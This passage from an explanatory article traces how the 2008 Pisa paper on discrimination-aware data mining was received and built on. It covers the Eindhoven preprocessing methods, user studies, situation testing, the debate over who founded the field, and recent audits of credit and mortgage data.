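Reading about the problems has not always prevented this. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, chose the German data partly because Fabris and colleagues had reported how widely researchers use it. They used its records to build 30,000 synthetic self-descriptions of loan applicants, to test whether a bank's data represent people faithfully. They mention the data's age and the oversampling as drawbacks, but praise the features for their "clear encoding".

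At least one recent project, *findr* (2026), avoids this problem. It develops transparent models of credit risk using the corrected South German Credit data, and compares borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. The younger group has 190 people, or 19% of the records.

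## How was the paper received, and did it found a field?

Researchers outside Pisa responded to the method within weeks of the KDD conference. On 23 September 2008, Turini gave a talk in Pisa on "Discrimination aware Data Mining", and Faisal Kamiran, of Eindhoven University of Technology, gave one on "Classification without Discrimination". Calders, who had developed the Eindhoven method with Kamiran, described both projects in the report on the visit.

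Calders asked where in a dataset discrimination is particularly high and how to train an unbiased classifier on biased data. The Pisa group had worked on the first question and the Eindhoven group on the second, so he described the projects as running "orthogonally" to each other. In the report, he identified the idea of a context as central to the Pisa work. He also considered it realistic to assume that the protected attribute is missing, and he called the use of background knowledge "elegant".

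The two groups planned to combine their methods by training an unbiased classifier on data with no column for ethnicity. They would estimate each person's ethnicity from sources such as census tables, add the estimate as an extra column, and allow for its uncertainty in the training. One difficulty was that the clues might conflict, for example if a person's postcode suggested they were black but their income and housing suggested otherwise. The groups decided to use existing tools for uncertain reasoning, such as Bayesian networks, instead of inventing their own.

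### From finding discrimination to preventing it

The Eindhoven group continued with prevention. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of positive outcomes. Their example has ten job applicants. An employer accepts four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. They describe several ways to remove such a gap from the training data before a program learns from it:

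- "Massaging" changes some of the outcomes. If one rejected woman becomes accepted and one accepted man becomes rejected, both rates are 60%. A ranking program picks the people whose outcomes to change.
- Reweighing leaves the outcomes alone and makes some records count for more. If each accepted woman counts as 1.5 people, each rejected woman as two thirds, each accepted man as 0.75 and the rejected man as two, both rates are again 60%.
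- Sampling has a similar effect for learning programs that cannot use weights, by duplicating some records and dropping others.

In their experiments, massaging and one form of sampling reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

Unlike the Pisa method, these techniques need the protected attribute in the training data, and they correct one overall gap. The invented bank has no overall gap between women and men, so these techniques would leave its records unchanged, including the refusals of older women who wanted car loans. The Pisa search would find those refusals, but a list of suspicious rules does not by itself produce a fair classifier.

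The Pisa researchers had their own method of preventing discrimination, which was to correct discriminatory rules. Pedreschi and colleagues tried it in 2009 on CPAR, a program that classifies people by combining rules. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, Hajian instead used the Pisa measures to clean the training data. Josep Domingo-Ferrer supervised the thesis in Tarragona, with Pedreschi as co-supervisor.

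Hajian's methods alter records until the discriminatory rules no longer count as discriminatory. At the invented bank, for example, the rule about older women and car loans has an extended lift of 80% / 30%, or 2.67. Suppose the analyst sets α at 2 and changes some of the women's refusals to approvals. After four changes the lift is exactly 2, which still counts as discriminatory. After five, the women's refusal rate is 30% and the overall rate is 17.5%, so the lift is 1.71 and the rule no longer counts as discriminatory.

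Hajian tested the methods on the Adult census records and the German credit data. The minimum support for the German data was 5%, or 50 borrowers, far higher than in the 2010 article. The thesis also combines this cleaning with anonymisation. Hajian found that doing both damaged the data no more, or only slightly more, than anonymisation alone.

### Do the tools help people decide?

Researchers usually judged such methods by counting the discriminatory rules removed, the harmless rules lost, and the new "ghost rules" created. Berendt and Preibusch (2014), in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*, tested whether the tools improved people's decisions. They believed theirs was the first published user-centred study of this kind.

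They recruited 215 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person a role and a tool. Some played bank clerks, who decided whether to grant a loan. The others played employees of an anti-discrimination agency, who judged whether a bank was likely to grant it. Each participant saw a description of an applicant and a few mined rules, drawn as bars for or against the loan. One version of the tool hid every rule that mentioned age, sex, nationality or marital status, another highlighted those rules in red, and a third showed all the rules without any marking.

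Participants who saw all the rules had to ignore those based on a forbidden trait, because using them led to the wrong answer. In both roles, people made significantly more correct decisions when those rules were hidden or highlighted than when they were unmarked. Berendt and Preibusch report no significant difference in decisions between hiding and highlighting.

The difference appeared in the reasons people gave. Bank clerks gave accurate and legitimate reasons most often when the tool hid the forbidden traits. Agency staff were better at identifying the factors in the rules, including discriminatory ones, when the tool highlighted them. Berendt and Preibusch conclude that hiding suits people who make decisions and highlighting suits people who monitor them. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker because the advantage of highlighting over hiding had a p-value of 0.02, above the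 study's significance threshold of 0.01.

Hiding the traits also did not stop everyone from thinking about them. Depending on the task, between 3% and 14% of the bank clerks with the hidden rules still gave at least one forbidden trait as a reason. Some participants may have inferred that an applicant was married from the mention of children.

The experiment simplified the problem a good deal. The rules were fictitious, few participants can have been loan officers, and the instructions treated any use of the four traits as discrimination, although the law allows exceptions. The experiment's main contribution to the debate over the 2008 paper is the practical point that a list of discriminatory rules is useful to a watchdog but may do some harm if shown to a loan officer.

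Berendt and Preibusch also object that the Pisa method needs a list of protected groups in advance, and so may miss new forms of discrimination. For example, mothers may face discrimination at work even where women in general do not. The objection is only partly right about mothers, because if the records show who has children, the Pisa search can treat parenthood as a context and compare mothers with all parents. But it would not look for discrimination against a group that nobody had listed, such as people with a particular accent.

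### Did similar people get different decisions?

The main later objection to the method is that a gap between groups does not show that a bank treated similar people differently. Older women who want car loans may have lower incomes or larger debts than other applicants. If so, the bank might also have refused men in the same position. Adding income to the context helps, but each added condition leaves fewer people to compare.

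Luong, Ruggieri and Turini replied in 2011 with a method based on situation testing. In the legal version, investigators send out pairs of applicants who are alike except for the protected trait and see whether they get the same treatment. The data mining version looks for such pairs in existing records, in four steps:

1. Take one person from the protected group who received a negative decision.
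2. Find the k most similar people in the protected group, where the analyst chooses k.
3. Find the k most similar people outside it.
4. Compare the two sets' rates of negative decisions. If the protected set's rate is higher by more than a chosen margin, flag the case as possible discrimination.

This makes the individual the unit of analysis, as in most discrimination complaints, but the result depends on how the analyst defines similarity. *Fairness Through Awareness*, also from 2011, has the same difficulty. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) summarise its principle as treating similar individuals similarly, and say that the need for an agreed measure of similarity is a major obstacle to using it.

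Another problem is that the protected trait may have affected the qualities on which people are compared. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) give the example of a woman who earns 35,000 and is refused a bank loan. Ordinary situation testing compares her with men who earn about the same, but if women earn less because of their sex, such men are the wrong comparison. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects salary and savings, to estimate what her salary and savings would be if she were a man. The estimated salary is 50,796. They then compare women like her with men like that hypothetical man.

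They tested both versions on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. With k set to 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women and the causal version flagged 288, including all 55.

The simulated bank judges applicants only by salary and account balance, so a man and a woman with the same figures always get the same decision. Even the 55 cases are therefore not evidence that the bank treated identical applicants differently. They probably arise close to the bank's cut-off, where a small difference in salary or balance can change the decision. The men in these comparisons earned 96,182 on average, and the women 94,372. The other 233 cases depend on the view that the bank should not have taken women's lower salaries at face value. That is a claim of indirect discrimination, and under European law the bank could try to justify its use of salary.

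The causal version does not always find more. Alvarez and Ruggieri also applied their own admission formula to survey data on 21,790 law school applicants. In the test for racial discrimination, again with k at 15, the ordinary version flagged 33 people and the causal version 256. In the test for sex discrimination, the figures were 77 and 78, and the ordinary version had more statistically significant cases, 57 compared with 43. The gain depends on how strongly the causal model links the trait to grades and test scores. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that a biased model will give biased results, and that nobody can establish a single true model.

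One of their results supports treating a combination of traits as a group of its own, which the original Pisa method can do. When they tested for discrimination by race and by sex separately, only eight non-white women had a case on both grounds. When they treated non-white women as one group, they found 130 cases.

### Who founded the field?

The 2008 paper's title gave the area a name. Kamiran and Calders list "discrimination-aware data mining" among their keywords, and Berendt and Preibusch use it for the whole area. Staab and colleagues put the paper first in their table of the literature and say it appears to be "one of the first articles" on the subject. Fabris and colleagues count it among the field's seminal works in their survey. Chouldechova and Roth, reporting on a 2018 workshop of about fifty experts, write that fairness had been a niche topic with a trickle of papers each year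 "at least since" the 2008 paper. The paper had 491 citations in the Scopus database as of May 2026, according to the repository of Italy's National Research Council.

That is strong evidence that the paper was early and well known, but researchers had been measuring fairness long before it. Caton and Haas (2020) recount in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that research on unfair tests and hiring grew after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. By the 1970s, researchers had distinguished fairness to groups from fairness to individuals, proposed several numerical measures, and shown that some of them were incompatible, but they never agreed on a definition. Within data mining, the computer scientist Chris Clifton had warned of discrimination in a 2003 tutorial.

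The Eindhoven work is the best reason to doubt that the field had a single founder. Calders's report cites a 2008 manuscript by Kamiran and Calders, so they had a working method within weeks of the KDD paper. The Pisa group has the earlier dated document, its technical report of September 2007. But Kamiran and Calders reasonably trace the problem of discrimination-aware classification to their own earlier papers, since the Pisa paper had not posed it in that form. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) seems to have had yet another origin, as its acknowledgments thank the computer scientist Amos Fiat for "a long and wonderful discussion which started this project".

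The groups soon worked together. Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues published a research plan with Domingo-Ferrer and several legal scholars in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (2011). The large growth in research came later. Caton and Haas counted the papers in their own survey and found a clear increase from 2016 and 2017.

Most of this later research resembles the Eindhoven work more than the Pisa work. Chouldechova and Roth write that it mainly concerns classifiers, and that most of it requires equal rates across a few large groups. They cite a 2010 paper by Calders and Sicco Verwer among the early examples of the measure closest to the one Kamiran and Calders used. They then describe a new direction in two 2018 papers, which require fairness in a vast number of small subgroups, such as every combination of protected traits. The Pisa group had been searching combinations of traits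 and circumstances for disparities ten years earlier, though only in past records and without a method for training a classifier to avoid them.

In the abstract of their 2010 article, Ruggieri and colleagues say they "introduce the problem" of discrimination discovery. The evidence supports this more limited claim much better than it supports calling the 2008 paper the origin of algorithmic fairness. The Pisa researchers founded research on using data mining to find discrimination in past decisions, and researchers in Eindhoven began the work on classifiers at almost the same time. Both groups took up questions that test researchers had studied decades before.

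### Who uses the method now?

The Pisa researchers soon tried to make the method usable by others. In *DCUBE*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) presented a system that stores the mined rules in a database, where an auditor can query them. In *A KDD process for discrimination discovery*, Ruggieri and Turini (2016) wrote that practitioners and legal scholars would accept such methods only if researchers provided case studies, better techniques and a settled procedure.

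At least one recent paper uses the approach as well as citing it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Calders and Pedreschi, applies rule mining in a classifier that can decline to make a prediction. The system first mines the classifier's predictions for groups at risk of discrimination. When a new person belongs to such a group, it uses situation testing to compare the prediction with the outcomes of similar people. If the prediction looks unfair, the system reverses it when the classifier is unsure. When the classifier is confident, the system normally passes the case to a human reviewer, with the rule that raised the concern.

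This design answers part of the objection about similar people, because a suspicious rule only starts an inquiry into the individual case. It also changes the original method considerably. Lenders and colleagues replace extended lift with the risk difference, and they mine each group separately so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. They also need the protected traits in the data, so they don't need the theorem about missing attributes.

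Other recent studies look for similar patterns by different means. Alvarez and Ruggieri cite the 2008 paper as an example of work that provides the kind of statistical evidence courts use, but their own method builds on situation testing. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) extracts rules that describe where a computer program discriminates. In a test hiring program, one rule correctly located the bias against some ethnicities in a narrow range of college rank and work experience. This is much like finding a context, but the rules come from a decision tree and are rated by how precisely they pick out discriminatory cases.

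A later mortgage audit shows why the Pisa group's choices still matter. In *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) mined 103,481 applications from the Chicago area. Lenders had refused 38.6% of black applicants and 20.9% of white ones, but the search found no rule that included race. Rathod and colleagues explain that they required a minimum support of 10%, and refused black applicants made up only about 6% of the records. They also required a minimum confidence of 50%, so the rule "black, then refused", with a confidence of 38.6%, would have failed even with a lower minimum support.

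The Pisa method would have divided that 38.6% by the overall refusal rate of 23.9%, giving an extended lift of 1.6. With so many records, even a minimum support of 1% would require more than 1,000 people to fit each rule, which avoids the tiny groups of the German experiment. These records also contain actual refusals, which the German data lack.

Rathod and colleagues did find the disparity when they sorted applicants into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. In one cluster, lenders refused 44.8% of black applicants and 20.3% of white ones. Applicants in the same cluster can still differ on all four measures, and the public records omit credit scores, so even this gap may partly reflect differences in credit risk.
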